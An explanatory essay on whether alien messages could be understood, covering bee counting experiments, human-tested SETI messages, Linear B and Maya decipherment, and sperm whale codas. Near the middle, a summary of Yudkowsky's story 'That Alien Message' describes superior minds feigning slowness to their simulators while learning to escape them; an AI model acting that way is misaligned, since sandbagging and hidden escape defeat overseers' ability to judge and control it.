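According to Monash Lens, bees have also learned to sort quantities into odd and even. An animal could do this by pairing off the shapes and checking whether one is left over, without representing how many there are. Bees have also learned to match symbols to quantities of two or three, which Howard and Dyer (2019) describe as symbolic communication with an insect "to a small extent".

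### What "more" meant to the bees

A bee that flies to the card with more shapes may be responding to something other than number. When the total black area stays the same, more shapes usually means a longer total edge and a higher spatial frequency, which is a measure of how often light and dark alternate across the picture. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested this with cards from the zero experiment. They trained ten bees to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer, and then separated number from the other cues:

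| Test | Choices expected from a bee using number | Actual choices that fitted the trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| New shapes, with the usual cues | Well above 50% | 71.3% |
| Two shapes on every card, but different cues | 50% | 32.5% |
| Two shapes against three, with the cues reversed | Well above 50% | 36.7% |

(In the middle row, where number doesn't determine a correct choice, the figure is the share of choices that went against the other cues.) The last row is the most telling, because bees trained on "more" mostly chose two shapes with a long edge over three with a short one. MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine neurons that responded only to spatial frequency. It reproduced the results on zero without a concept of zero, because a blank card has the lowest possible spatial frequency.

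This is also a problem for Minsky's answer about "green". The bees and their trainers attached different meanings to "more", and the usual test didn't reveal the difference. Neither meaning was vastly more complicated than the other, and the one the bees learned may even have been simpler for a bee.

The dispute continues. Zanon and Vallortigara (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, object that earlier analyses left out the low spatial frequencies that bee vision depends on, and so may have found links between number and spatial frequency that a bee would not see. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, Zanon says that a corrected analysis leaves "actual sensitivity to number". This weakens the case for spatial frequency as the explanation, but it does not clearly account for the bees that preferred two shapes to three, because those cards also differed in edge length. MaBouDi and colleagues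 suggest a stronger test, having an animal match numbers across different senses. Monkeys have matched a mixed series of shapes and tones to a picture with the same number of squares.

Even if bees do represent number, this is limited evidence about aliens, because humans chose the tasks and bees seem to make little use of number without training. *Spontaneous quantity discrimination of artificial flowers by foraging honeybees*, by Howard, Schramme and colleagues, tested 520 bees, including controls, that had no training with numbers. Those that had learned that a yellow circle meant sugar preferred four circles to one but showed no preference between four and twenty, though they may have been able to tell them apart.

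Monash Lens points out that bees that can add or subtract one could, in theory, represent all the natural numbers. But this works only if a bee can apply the rule repeatedly to its own results, and the experiment stopped at five. Until someone shows that bees can repeat the rule in this way, they seem closer to Narens's example of a mind that can do particular sums without a general idea of number.

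Humans and bees are also not two independent cases. Their last common ancestor lived more than 600 million years ago, according to the team's more recent figure (the 2019 paper says over 400 million). In Quanta Magazine's *Secrets of Math From the Bee Whisperer*, Howard says that numerical abilities appear to go back to a common ancestor, so they may have evolved only once. If they evolved separately in the two lineages, that would be some evidence that other intelligences would develop them too. But even then, both species evolved on a planet where they had to deal with separate things, such as flowers and landmarks.

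### Whether understanding needs shared purposes

Minsky limits his argument to beings that solve the kinds of problems humans recognise. Wolfram thinks this leaves out most of what could count as intelligence. He holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, such as the weather, carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. A probe could repeatedly disturb a storm on another planet and record how its pattern changed. The exchange might look much like a conversation, even though the storm has no purpose that a human could recognise.

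Minsky would reply that it makes no sense to call a storm intelligent if nobody can say how its intelligence resembles ours. To that extent, he and Wolfram disagree about the word "intelligent". But if Wolfram is right, computing power alone doesn't give a system objects, causes or goals. Minsky derives these from the pressures on a creature that must survive with limited resources, so his argument covers only minds that developed under those pressures.

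In *Compression, the Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021), the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett argues that two minds must share purposes to understand each other. We work out what others mean by constructing a reason for their behaviour, he says, and this requires both sides to have similar compulsions and experiences. If an alien's reasons are ones no human would think of, its signals may mean nothing to us, even if both sides can count well.

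The bee experiments fit this view rather well. The researchers could teach bees what blue and yellow meant because bees want sugar and avoid quinine, and each bee in the addition experiment found out 100 times whether it had chosen correctly. Listeners to a radio message would get no such rewards and no feedback on whether they had understood it.

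## Messages for aliens tested on human readers

Since the early 1960s, several people have written messages for aliens and given them to other humans, to see how much a reader can work out alone.

### Drake's picture and Oliver's

After a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, in 1961, Frank Drake composed a message of 551 bits (ones and zeros) and sent it to the other attendees. Apart from 1 × 551, the only way to write 551 as a product of two whole numbers is 19 × 29, so a reader who suspects a picture has just two grids to try. With the ones as dark squares, the right grid shows a picture that Sonesson (2013) describes in *Preparations for discussing constructivism with a Martian (the second coming)* as a stocky biped beside the Sun and nine planets, with an oxygen atom and a carbon atom.

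Only the engineer Bernard Oliver solved Drake's message, according to *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*, a Scientific American article by Drake's daughter Nadia. He replied in the same code with a picture of a martini glass and an olive. His reply shows that he had found the grid, but not how much of the picture he had understood. Heller (2017) adds in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* that an electronics engineer also solved the message about a year later, after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code breakers.

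Some accounts confuse Drake's 551-bit message with others. daviddarling.info says Drake's message had 1,271 bits, but the cryptologist Lambros Callimahos, in *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, attributes the 1,271-bit picture to Oliver, who created it as an example after the meeting. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* says Drake tested the Arecibo message on colleagues and none of them could read it. This is probably a garbled account of the 551-bit test.

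| Message | Main author | Bits | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sent to the Green Bank group | Drake | 551 | 19 × 29 |
| Example made up after the meeting | Oliver | 1,271 | 31 × 41 |
| Arecibo message, 1974 | Drake | 1,679 | 23 × 73 |

Callimahos's reading of Oliver's picture shows that finding the grid is easier than interpreting the picture. One of two upright figures points to the fourth planet, so the senders presumably live there. A wavy line and a fish beside the third planet suggest that they have visited Earth and found water. The other figure points to the number six, so perhaps they have six fingers on each hand and count in twelves. A bracket next to her contains the number eleven. If the unit is the signal's wavelength of 21 centimetres, she is 11 × 21 = 231 centimetres tall. Almost every step depends on knowing that an outstretched hand points to something, or that a bracket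 beside a figure shows its height.

The Arecibo message is travelling to the star cluster Messier 13, about 25,000 light years away. It shows a human, the solar system, the telescope and the chemistry of DNA. *Testing SETI Message Designs* found no evidence that anyone had tested whether a reader could decipher it.

### Twelve hours with pencil and paper

Michael Busch and Rachel Reddick ran their own test. Busch wrote a message without pictures, because he thought pictures might favour human readers, and Reddick tried to read it. The message had 113,960 digits, each 0, 1, 2 or 3, and repeated its contents about three times, leaving roughly 75 kilobits of distinct material. Reddick's copy lacked the first 10 to 20% and about 2% of the rest, as if a telescope had started recording late and sometimes failed. Busch told her in advance that the message did not use the picture grids of earlier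 messages.

She worked mostly with pencil and paper. Every "word" had eight digits, and two words, 00000000 and 00010000, were far more common than the others and appeared almost equally often. The pair 00010000 00000000 came up frequently between other words, but the same pair in reverse order never did. Reddick concluded that the two words were brackets. A closing bracket followed by an opening one marks the place where one statement ends and the next begins, whereas the reverse order would enclose nothing. Then she could read lines like these:

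| Line in the message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ( 10000003 01000001 10000003 ) | 3 = 3 |
| ( 10022133 01000001 10022133 ) | 671 = 671 |
| ( 10000000 01000001 20000000 ) | 0 = −0 |
| ( 10000001 01000100 20000001 ) | 1 ≠ −1 |
| ( 10000001 01000100 10000000 ) | 1 ≠ 0 |

The first digit of a number gives its sign, 1 for positive and 2 for negative, and the other digits give its size in base four. So the size digits 22133 mean 2 × 256 + 2 × 64 + 1 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 3 = 671. The last two rows would also be true if 01000100 meant "is greater than", but another line in the message, 870 ≠ 871, rules this out. The message doesn't rule out every alternative so clearly. The first three rows would also be true if 01000001 meant "is no greater than", and a reader who prefers "equals" is guessing what a teacher would say first, as Freudenthal's pupils had to.

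Arithmetic follows, then a little algebra. The message introduces the word for "or" through equations with two solutions, such as x² = 1, where x = 1 or x = −1. It also defines the constants π and e. The published decoding gives e as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. A reader who did not know e could have found the mistake, because another line correctly gives e² as 7.38906. Someone who learned e at school can recognise it despite the wrong digits, especially since the message also includes the equation e^(iπ) = −1.

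Reddick found the next step, from mathematics to physics, the hardest. Busch could not use kilograms or metres, so he began with numbers that are the same in any system of units. One is the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's:

μ = 1836.15267

mass of proton = μ × mass of electron

The reader can reconstruct a set of units from several such numbers and some formulas that connect them. This is difficult because, although a reader can check arithmetic by doing the sum, no calculation within the message can show that 1836.15267 is the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's. The reader must have measured the same ratio and must think of it as a ratio of masses.

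Reddick decoded the rest of the message quickly. It lists the isotopes of common elements, moves on to molecules, and ends by describing the Sun and its planets. One planet has an atmosphere rich in oxygen, which hints at life, and its orbit fits the slow changes in the signal's frequency, so it must be the senders' home. Reddick decoded all of this correctly in about twelve hours. But she already knew what the Sun is made of, and she recognised the formulas for water, hydrogen and oxygen and used them to work out the chemical notation. Busch had meant her to use the notation to work out the formulas.

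Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five undergraduates, who each spent at most an hour on it. Three found the brackets, and two of those also worked out "=", "≠" and the integers. The students might have got further with more time, so the test is better evidence about the first steps than about the whole design.

### Heller's greeting card

René Heller, an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research in Göttingen, wanted to test a message on many more readers. On 26 April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook and asked people to imagine that the bits had arrived as radio pulses from a star about 50 light years away. The number of bits is 7 × 359 × 757, which gives seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page shows a frame, the second lists the numbers from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four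 are pictures of a wave, an alien, the aliens' transmitter and a group of astronomical bodies.

Above each picture are two very large numbers, one for a length and one for a time. To give them units, Heller used three constants of nature that any physicist could measure: the strength of gravity (G), Planck's constant (h) and the speed of light (c). Together they yield exactly one length, up to a numerical factor, and dividing that length by the speed of light yields a time:

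unit of length = √(Gh/c³) ≈ 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres

unit of time = unit of length ÷ c ≈ 1.35 × 10⁻⁴³ seconds

Readers can use the page with the wave to check that they have found the right units. Its first number, 1.6368 × 10³⁴, converts to 66.3 centimetres, the signal's wavelength. Its second converts to 50 years, the time the signal took to arrive. On the alien's page, the same units give a height of 2.45 metres and a lifespan of 180 years.

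Human physicists usually put h/2π rather than h into these formulas. Heller left out the 2π on purpose, to imitate a different scientific tradition, and some contestants noticed that his units were about 2.5 times too large. This is the very problem that Freudenthal had raised in his letter to Lederberg. It did little harm here because contestants could use the wavelength as an anchor and get the alien's height by simple proportion:

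66.3 cm × (6.048 × 10³⁴) ÷ (1.6368 × 10³⁴) ≈ 245 cm

Readers identified the unit of time less reliably. Many took the second number on the wave's page to be the wave's period, which Heller admits would have been the more plausible choice. The period is about two billionths of a second, so this reading would have given the aliens a lifespan of about eight billionths of a second. One of Heller's published hints prevented this mistake by telling contestants to look for 50 years on that page.

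Heller received 305 replies, including failed attempts, requests for hints, insults and reports of unrelated encounters with aliens. The 66 correct replies came from 71 people, two of them still at school. About half of the solutions were independent, and the others drew on online discussions. Most answers that came in after somebody posted a spoiler on Reddit were correct.

The contestants also had help that no alien message would provide. Heller had asked them six questions, such as "What is the typical body height of our interstellar counterparts?", from which they could tell what the numbers measured. He concedes that readers might not have matched the numbers to the pictures without these questions. Readers can also find meaning that the sender did not intend. One contestant pointed out that 359 is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle, but this was a coincidence.

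### A Sign in Space

In the next large test, readers received no questions or hints. The artist Daniela de Paulis wrote a message with the programmer Giacomo Miceli and the astronomer Roy Smits, and in May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it to Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA) reports that an online community of 5,000 people took ten days to extract the message from the raw radio data. The extracted message was a picture of white dots in five clusters on a black background.

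Making sense of the dots took another year. People suggested that they showed a star map, Morse code, molecules and much else. Nicioli reports in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* that the designers would neither confirm nor reject any idea until they received the right one. It came in June 2024 from Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer in the United States, and his daughter Keli. He had experimented with cellular automata for decades and suspected that a two-dimensional version of Wolfram's rows of cells had produced the dots.

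In *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, De Paulis quotes the solver to show that the rule was very simple. It divides the picture into blocks of two by two cells. If a block contains exactly one white dot, the dot moves one corner anticlockwise, and all other blocks stay as they are. The division then shifts and the process repeats. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, then drift apart a moment later.

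In the diagrams, the number of dots in each clump identifies a chemical element by its atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus:

| Dots in the clump | Element |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hydrogen |
| 6 | Carbon |
| 7 | Nitrogen |
| 8 | Oxygen |

Glycine, the simplest amino acid, has two carbon atoms, five hydrogen, one nitrogen and two oxygen. The notation shows each atom as its atomic number in dots, so a full diagram of glycine would need two clumps of six dots, five single dots, one clump of seven and two of eight. A chemist anywhere could in principle recognise these counts. But the diagrams also use one line for a single chemical bond and two for a double bond, which is a human way of drawing. Chaffin called the notation "universal (hopefully)". He told Nicioli that he had recognised the amino acids at once from school chemistry classes.

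He also singled out step 6,625 because he recognized the molecular diagrams. The message's header supplied the rule, but the automaton displays the molecules for only about a tenth of a second, and a reader who had never seen such a diagram might have missed them.

The solution also left the meaning of the message unsettled. The rule works in reverse too, so a reader can watch scattered atoms assemble into the ingredients of life or watch those ingredients fall apart and disperse. One of Ken Chaffin's favourite interpretations is panspermia, the theory that life spreads through the universe. Keli thinks the senders might just be saying hello. The designers have confirmed only the amino acids, and De Paulis doubts that people would ever agree on the meaning of a real message.

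### Whether pictures need conventions

Most of these messages contain pictures, as do the metal plaques that NASA attached to its Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft in the early 1970s. The plaques show a man and a woman, the hydrogen atom, the Sun's position relative to pulsars (stars that emit regular pulses) and the craft's route out of the solar system. The reasoning, according to the Planetary Society's *The Pioneer Plaque*, was that people cannot know what senses an alien has, but science is the language they most likely share because both live in the same universe.

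The art historian Ernst Gombrich objected, in his essay "The Visual Image", that viewers recognise in a picture only what they already know. His best-known example is the arrowhead that marks the spacecraft's direction. It would mean nothing to beings who had never used anything like a bow and arrow. Scientific American's *Graphical Perspective* makes a similar point about the human figures, which are drawn with perspective to suggest depth, a technique that artists had to invent.

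The psychologist Douglas Vakoch raises a more general worry, which he calls the incommensurability problem. As Sonesson, a specialist in the theory of signs, summarizes it, scientists on Earth already build different models depending on their social and historical backgrounds, so the models of scientists with another biology on another planet might differ far more. For example, Vakoch and the researcher Michael Arbib suggest that aliens might look at Drake's biped upside down and see something else.

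Sonesson thinks this criticism misdescribes human vision. If you slowly turn an upside-down picture, at some point you see the figure without needing any agreement about which way is up. He also cites an experiment by the psychologist Julian Hochberg, in which a child of 19 months understood pictures on first seeing them. People from cultures without pictures also learn to use them easily. If pictures worked by convention alone, as words do, neither the child nor these people could have done this without instruction.

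But this reply gives little reason to expect aliens to understand our pictures. Sonesson argues that humans see pictures so directly because of how they evolved on Earth. They treat an outline as the edge of an object and a flat surface as a stand-in for a solid scene, and another species might do neither. Its members would then have to use explicit rules to work out what a human child sees at a glance. Sonesson extends the argument to science, since aliens may know about hydrogen and pulsars and still not represent them with marks like ours.

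Heller accepts some of this risk because he doubts that symbols alone are enough. He argues that a purely mathematical message might teach the receiver a grammar, but that pictures are needed to link its symbols to things. Busch's message is a partial counterexample, since it identifies the Sun by its mass, temperature and composition without a picture. But it is hard to see how the same method could identify a hand or a conversation.

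### What human readers can stand in for

Reddick also tried one of the Cosmic Call messages, which were sent as pictures from a radar station in Crimea. She found it trivial, because she only had to adjust the width of her text editor window until the pictures lined up, whereas Busch's message had taken her twelve hours. The pictures may have been easier only because the sender and reader had the same kind of eyes, so this result alone may not be a good reason to choose pictures for a message to aliens.

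Heller says a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because it would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently, and modern communications have connected all human astronomers. Trials with humans are therefore much better at exposing faults than at proving that a design works. When people who share the sender's biology and schooling make mistakes, as many did with Heller's unit of time, they reveal an ambiguity that could also mislead aliens. Reddick's twelve hours also showed that a reader can cope with a missing beginning, and where the reasoning is hardest to follow. When human readers succeed, though, it is difficult to tell how much of their understanding came from the message rather than from what they already knew.

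A language model used as a test reader would have the same weakness, since its training text includes chemistry textbooks and probably some of these messages and their solutions. According to *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*, one participant in A Sign in Space asked ChatGPT to devise a plausible first-contact message as a starting point, but the solution came from Chaffin's simulations.

### A reader far abler than the sender

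Human readers may also be a poor guide because an alien, or an AI system, could be much better at interpreting a message. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average person is brilliant by our standards and minds like Einstein's are a thousand times as common. One day, stars across the galaxy begin to change in brightness, one each second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of 256. The changes form a string of bits, which stops after about a month and a half at 4,194,304 bits, or 512 × 256 groups of 32.

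Neighbouring groups resemble each other, as pixels in a picture do, but more strongly in one direction of the grid than in the other. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as the starting state of a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits the five-dimensional objects having moved slightly, and looks nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. By the fifth grid, the physicists know almost exactly what they will receive before it arrives.

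Their way of checking themselves is better than any used in the real tests. Occasionally they show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a grid and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The students can therefore learn from the data whether they are right, whereas Heller's contestants needed Heller to tell them. But the check covers only predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell's Alice and Bob also agreed on those.

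Yudkowsky argues that humans use only a tiny fraction of the information that reaches them. One more bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but 20 well-chosen bits could still single out one possibility among a million. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

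He does not claim that it would prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. The two theories differ far too little in this case for a webcam to record, so three frames could hardly justify that preference. Einstein's theory could be on the list only because it is simple. As with Minsky's Turing machines, simplicity depends partly on the language a mind uses, and the choice of language matters more when the mind has less data. Members of the online forum LessWrong took up the story in a decoding contest in June 2022, but human contestants can't show what a far more capable mind would do.

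The story's readers also have easier material than Reddick had. The grids are, in effect, frames of a film about another world, so the regularities of that world appear in the data whether or not the senders meant to teach them. A reader trying to work out a symbol for "polite" has no such regularities to use. In the story, the readers work out much of the senders' physics before they see any words. Thousands of years later, they see creatures moving objects with some tentacles and making signs with others, and understand that the creatures are teaching them how to say "rock".

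By then the readers have concluded that their teachers are not very clever and that their own universe is probably a simulation on the teachers' computer. They decide to act like slow pupils while they learn how to get out. The aliens can judge them only by their answers and never suspect anything.

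## Decoding without the sender's help: Linear B and sperm whales

Drake, Busch and Heller all wanted strangers to understand their messages. The clerks who wrote on clay tablets at Knossos, in Crete, more than three thousand years ago were only keeping accounts for their own palace. Archaeologists began digging up the tablets in 1900, but for half a century nobody could read the script, Linear B, because there was no bilingual text and nobody knew the language. Sperm whales, which exchange patterns of clicks, don't help us understand them either. People have found a great deal of structure in both the script and the clicks, but they have worked out the meaning of only the script.

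### A grid without sounds

Scholars could tell from the start that many of the tablets were lists, because they have small pictures of people, chariots or jars next to strokes that are obviously numbers. The rest of the writing uses about 90 signs. Richard Saint-Gelais, in an essay in Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), explains that the number of signs in a script is a clue to what each sign stands for. Human alphabets have roughly 20 to 40 signs, scripts that spell syllables have about 100, and scripts whose signs stand for ideas have many more. These signs therefore probably stood for syllables, such as "ta" or "to".

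In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober looked for words that began alike and ended differently. Here are two groups of the kind she found, with the numbers that scholars now use for the signs:

| First form | Second form | Third form |
|---|---|---|
| 70-52-41-36 | 70-52-41-57 | 70-52-12 |
| 03-28-37-36 | 03-28-37-57 | 03-28-05 |

Kober took these for grammatical endings, like those of Latin. Suppose that the unchanging part of a word ends in a consonant and the ending begins with a vowel. In a script of syllables, a single sign has to spell both. In the top row, signs 41 and 12 would then share a consonant, and in the bottom row 37 and 05 would share another. Signs 41 and 37 come before the same endings, so they should have the same vowel, and so should 12 and 05:

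| | One vowel | Another vowel |
|---|---|---|
| One consonant | 41 | 12 |
| Another consonant | 37 | 05 |

Kober placed ten signs in a table like this before she died in 1950. Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended it to several dozen signs, using other clues such as alternative spellings of the same word. His grid showed which signs shared a sound, but not what any of the sounds were. If he had swapped the labels of two consonants throughout, the grid would have fitted the evidence just as well.

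### Place names as the anchor

In 1952 Ventris noticed that some of Kober's words appeared on tablets from Crete but not on tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland. He guessed they were names of Cretan towns. Towns often keep their names when the local language changes, and later Greek writers mention several towns in Crete, including Amnisos, the port of Knossos.

He already had a few tentative sounds. Sign 08 was so common at the beginning of words that it was probably a plain vowel, perhaps "a". Two other signs resembled signs in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could read, which suggested "na" for 06 and "ti" for 37. On the grid, sign 30 had the consonant of the first and the vowel of the second, so it should be "ni". One of the words then became

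08-73-30-12 = a-?-ni-?

This would fit Amnisos if the scribes had spelled it a-mi-ni-so, leaving off the final "s". Sign 12 would then be "so", and the grid could be used to work out other signs. Sign 52 had the consonant of "ni" and the vowel of "so", making it "no". That turned 70-52-12 into ?-no-so, which looked like Knossos. Sign 05 had the consonant of "ti" and the vowel of "so", making it "to". That meant 03-28-05 ended in "to", as a short spelling of Phaistos would.

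A wrong guess would also have spread through the grid and probably turned the tablets into nonsense. Instead, Ventris began to recognise Greek words, such as *to-so* ("so much") before totals. He had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, and at first called the Greek idea a frivolous digression.

Ventris used the place names to work out sounds, which led him to Greek, and Greek gave him the meanings of ordinary words. Saint-Gelais's brief account goes straight from the grid to Greek, but Ventris could not have identified the language from the grid alone.

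In 1953 the archaeologist Carl Blegen tried Ventris's new readings on a tablet from Pylos that Ventris had not used in the decipherment. The Greek word for tripods appeared next to a picture of a three-legged cauldron. Words meaning "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless" appeared next to pots with four handles, three handles and none. Because the pictures did not depend on the readings, Blegen could use them to test whether the readings gave the right meanings.

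Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can pronounce much of it roughly, but they can't understand it because the sounds match no known language. Etruscan, the language that Lederberg asked Freudenthal about, is similar. More than 10,000 funerary inscriptions survive in a script like that of the early Greeks. Scholars understand many of the short formulas on tombs, so the Maya specialist Michael Coe's statement that Etruscan "can be read, but it has never been translated" is a little too strong.

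### The Maya astronomers who turned out to be kings

In the same collection, the anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley argue that the Maya script is a better guide to alien messages than the medieval recovery of Greek learning, which SETI researchers liked to cite. Arabic and Latin scholars could learn each other's languages, but the Maya were about as remote from their European readers as any civilisation on Earth.

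Scholars first made progress on Maya writing through its mathematics. By the 1860s a French priest, Brasseur de Bourbourg, could work out the rudiments of the calendar and of the numbers, in which a dot is one and a bar is five. According to Finney and Bentley, this seems to have delayed the decipherment of the rest, because it encouraged scholars to think that the signs stood directly for ideas and not for speech. The carvings on an altar at Copán show the city's 16 rulers, but some scholars took them for a congress of astronomers. In 1952 the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov showed that the signs stood for syllables and units of meaning in spoken Mayan. Most of the roughly three million Maya alive today still speak Mayan languages, which gave decipherers a known reference for the signs that the numbers had not provided.

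Finney presented this argument at a space congress in Jerusalem in 1994, and members of the audience lectured him on prime numbers. The astronomer Jean Heidmann replied that aliens need only transmit their encyclopaedia. Kathryn Denning, an archaeologist, points out that repetition in a long text helps a reader recognise it as language and repair damaged passages, but the reader must still understand the language to know what the text means. She gives the example of the symbols of the ancient Indus civilisation. About 4,000 texts survive, and scholars have published more than 100 attempts at decipherment since the 1800s without much success. Some researchers think the symbols do not represent a language, though others find statistical patterns in them like those of language.

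The Maya were not trying to teach anyone, so their case is a closer match for overheard signals than for a message like Busch's, which uses numbers to introduce each new step. Saint-Gelais doubts that even a helpful sender could write a message that explains itself, because the reader must also interpret the explanation. He recommends sending many different messages, so that readers can test a guess about one against the next. Readers may also find clues that nobody intended, such as the blank space at the end of an inscription's last line, which can show which way to read the text.

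### Programs that need a relative

Programs can now repeat part of what Ventris did. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) describes one that matches words in a lost language with their cognates in a known one. Cognates are words with a common ancestor, like English "father" and German "Vater". A neural network learns which characters in one script tend to correspond to which in the other. The program then pairs the two lists of words so that the spellings fit as well as possible overall, and uses these pairs to train the network further.

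The program correctly translated 67.3% of the Linear B words that had Greek cognates. On Ugaritic, an ancient language of Syria related to Hebrew, it beat the best earlier result by 5.5 percentage points. But the program was given the language to compare with Linear B, which Ventris had taken years to identify.

Without a related language, the program has no second list of words to match. It could still pair the words of Linear A with those of Finnish, because any two lists have a best pairing, but somebody would then have to judge whether the fit was better than chance. Some of the same researchers later compared Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that scholars can pronounce but not understand, with several possible relatives and found none close enough to count as related.

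### The structure of whale codas

Sperm whale communication has no known relative of this kind. The whales communicate in codas, groups of 3 to 40 clicks that usually last less than two seconds. The notation "1+1+3" means two separate clicks followed by three close together. Researchers had counted about 150 types of coda worldwide, 21 of them in the Caribbean. Project CETI, a non-profit that works mainly off Dominica, hopes to use machine learning to translate codas.

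Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales. They split each coda into four features:

| Feature | What varies |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | The relative spacing of the clicks |
| Tempo | The coda's overall length, which clusters around a few values |
| Rubato | Small, gradual changes in length from one coda to the next |
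| Ornamentation | An extra click at the end |

Whales seem to notice these features in one another's codas. When two whales' codas overlapped, their lengths differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that did not overlap. Ornaments occurred in only 4% of codas, but after an ornament, another whale was more likely than usual to join in, pause or stop.

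According to *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026), the whales frequently use at least 143 combinations of the four features. If they used 143 combinations equally often, each coda could carry about 7.2 bits (log₂ 143), compared with 4.4 bits for 21 types. The 7.2-bit figure is a limit on what a coda could convey and is not evidence that whales use the extra capacity.

In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) describe another feature, found in the clicks' frequencies. Of the 1,214 codas they analysed, some had one strong band of frequencies below 10 kilohertz and others had two. They call these the "a" and "i" coda vowels, because in human speech the bands lie closer together in [a] than in [i]. In some codas the bands rise or fall, as they do in diphthongs. The clicks in a coda are usually all of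 the same kind, which suggests that whales control the difference. Beguš and colleagues stress that the names are analogies. Changing a vowel in English can turn "bat" into "bit", but nobody has found that changing a coda's vowel does anything similar.

They got the hint from a generative model, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. They had earlier trained one to imitate codas and then examined which properties it used to encode information. These included the number and timing of clicks, which researchers already thought important, and frequency properties, which researchers had overlooked.

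WhAM, a more recent model, represents recorded sound as a sequence of discrete units and learns to fill in hidden ones. It can then turn another sound into a coda. Its designers describe it as a step "towards a translative model", but this kind of translation changes only how something sounds. They also test whether its internal representations help to classify codas. A model could do well at both tasks without representing what a coda means, if codas mean anything.

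### What researchers know about meaning

The best-established meaning of codas is social. Sperm whales live in clans with their own repertoires, and Beguš and colleagues cite several studies in which codas signal clan identity. Simms (2026), in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'*, reports that the Mediterranean population may be splitting into two groups with separate dialects. Similarly, a listener can tell from an accent where somebody comes from without understanding a word. Beguš and colleagues think it possible or even likely that codas also refer to things, but nobody has yet shown that any do.

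National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) describes a Project CETI study of shipping noise. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several Caribbean whales near vessels shortened the gaps between clicks in their codas and used one coda pattern more than another. The whales could be remarking on the ship, but they could also be agitated or trying to make themselves heard, just as people raise their voices in a noisy room whatever they are talking about.

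Even the structure of the exchanges is uncertain. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, returned to Sharma and colleagues' data to see whether whales take turns as people do. In 13.6% of successive pairs, one whale began a coda within two seconds of the end of another's. When he shuffled each whale's own pauses, which removes any coordination between whales, the figure rose to 23.4%. But overlaps were more common in the real data than in his shuffled or shifted versions (25.4% against about 16%). The whales seem to call together or else wait. However, the recordings show only when sounds arrived, and a delay of one second between the animals would remove both effects.

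### Translation by ruling out nonsense

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask whether someone could translate whale codas from recordings alone, with no bilingual text and no known relative. They define success by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in both languages. If f⋆ is her translation and f_θ is a candidate's, the candidate's error is

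err(θ) = the probability that f_θ(x) ≠ f⋆(x) for a random whale text x.

The learner never hears the mermaid and has only a "prior", which scores how plausible an English sentence is as the translation of something a whale communicated. It chooses the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall.

A language model could provide these scores. GPT-3 gave "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". After the words "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger sentence.

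Comparing several texts can expose a translation error that seems plausible in one. Suppose a candidate translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" is plausible by itself, but the next passage mentions many sea turtles at the reef, and GPT-3 assigned the combination about a ten-thousandth of the correct version's probability. If the translator also changes "reef" in the second passage, the turtles are in the deep ocean, which is implausible too.

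Earlier methods relied on the two languages having similar statistics, so that there was almost only one way to match one to the other. Translation between neural networks' embeddings without paired data relies on the same idea. Whales do not talk about everything people do, so Goldwasser and colleagues require only that true translations fall within the range of plausible English.

They work out how much data this takes in two simplified models. In one, a fraction α of all sentences is nonsense that neither side would produce, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A candidate that mistranslates a fraction ε of texts then produces nonsense with a probability of roughly αε per text. If there are |Θ| candidates, m texts should eliminate all those with an error of ε or more when

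|Θ| × (1 − αε)ᵐ < 1.

With 100,000 candidates that are wrong about everything, this takes about 110 texts if a tenth of sentences are nonsense and 17 if half are. The paper's exact result is that, with high probability and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)),

where |T| is the number of different texts in the whale language. More recordings help only up to that number. A language with very few possible texts would never rule out enough candidates, so a richer language is easier to translate.

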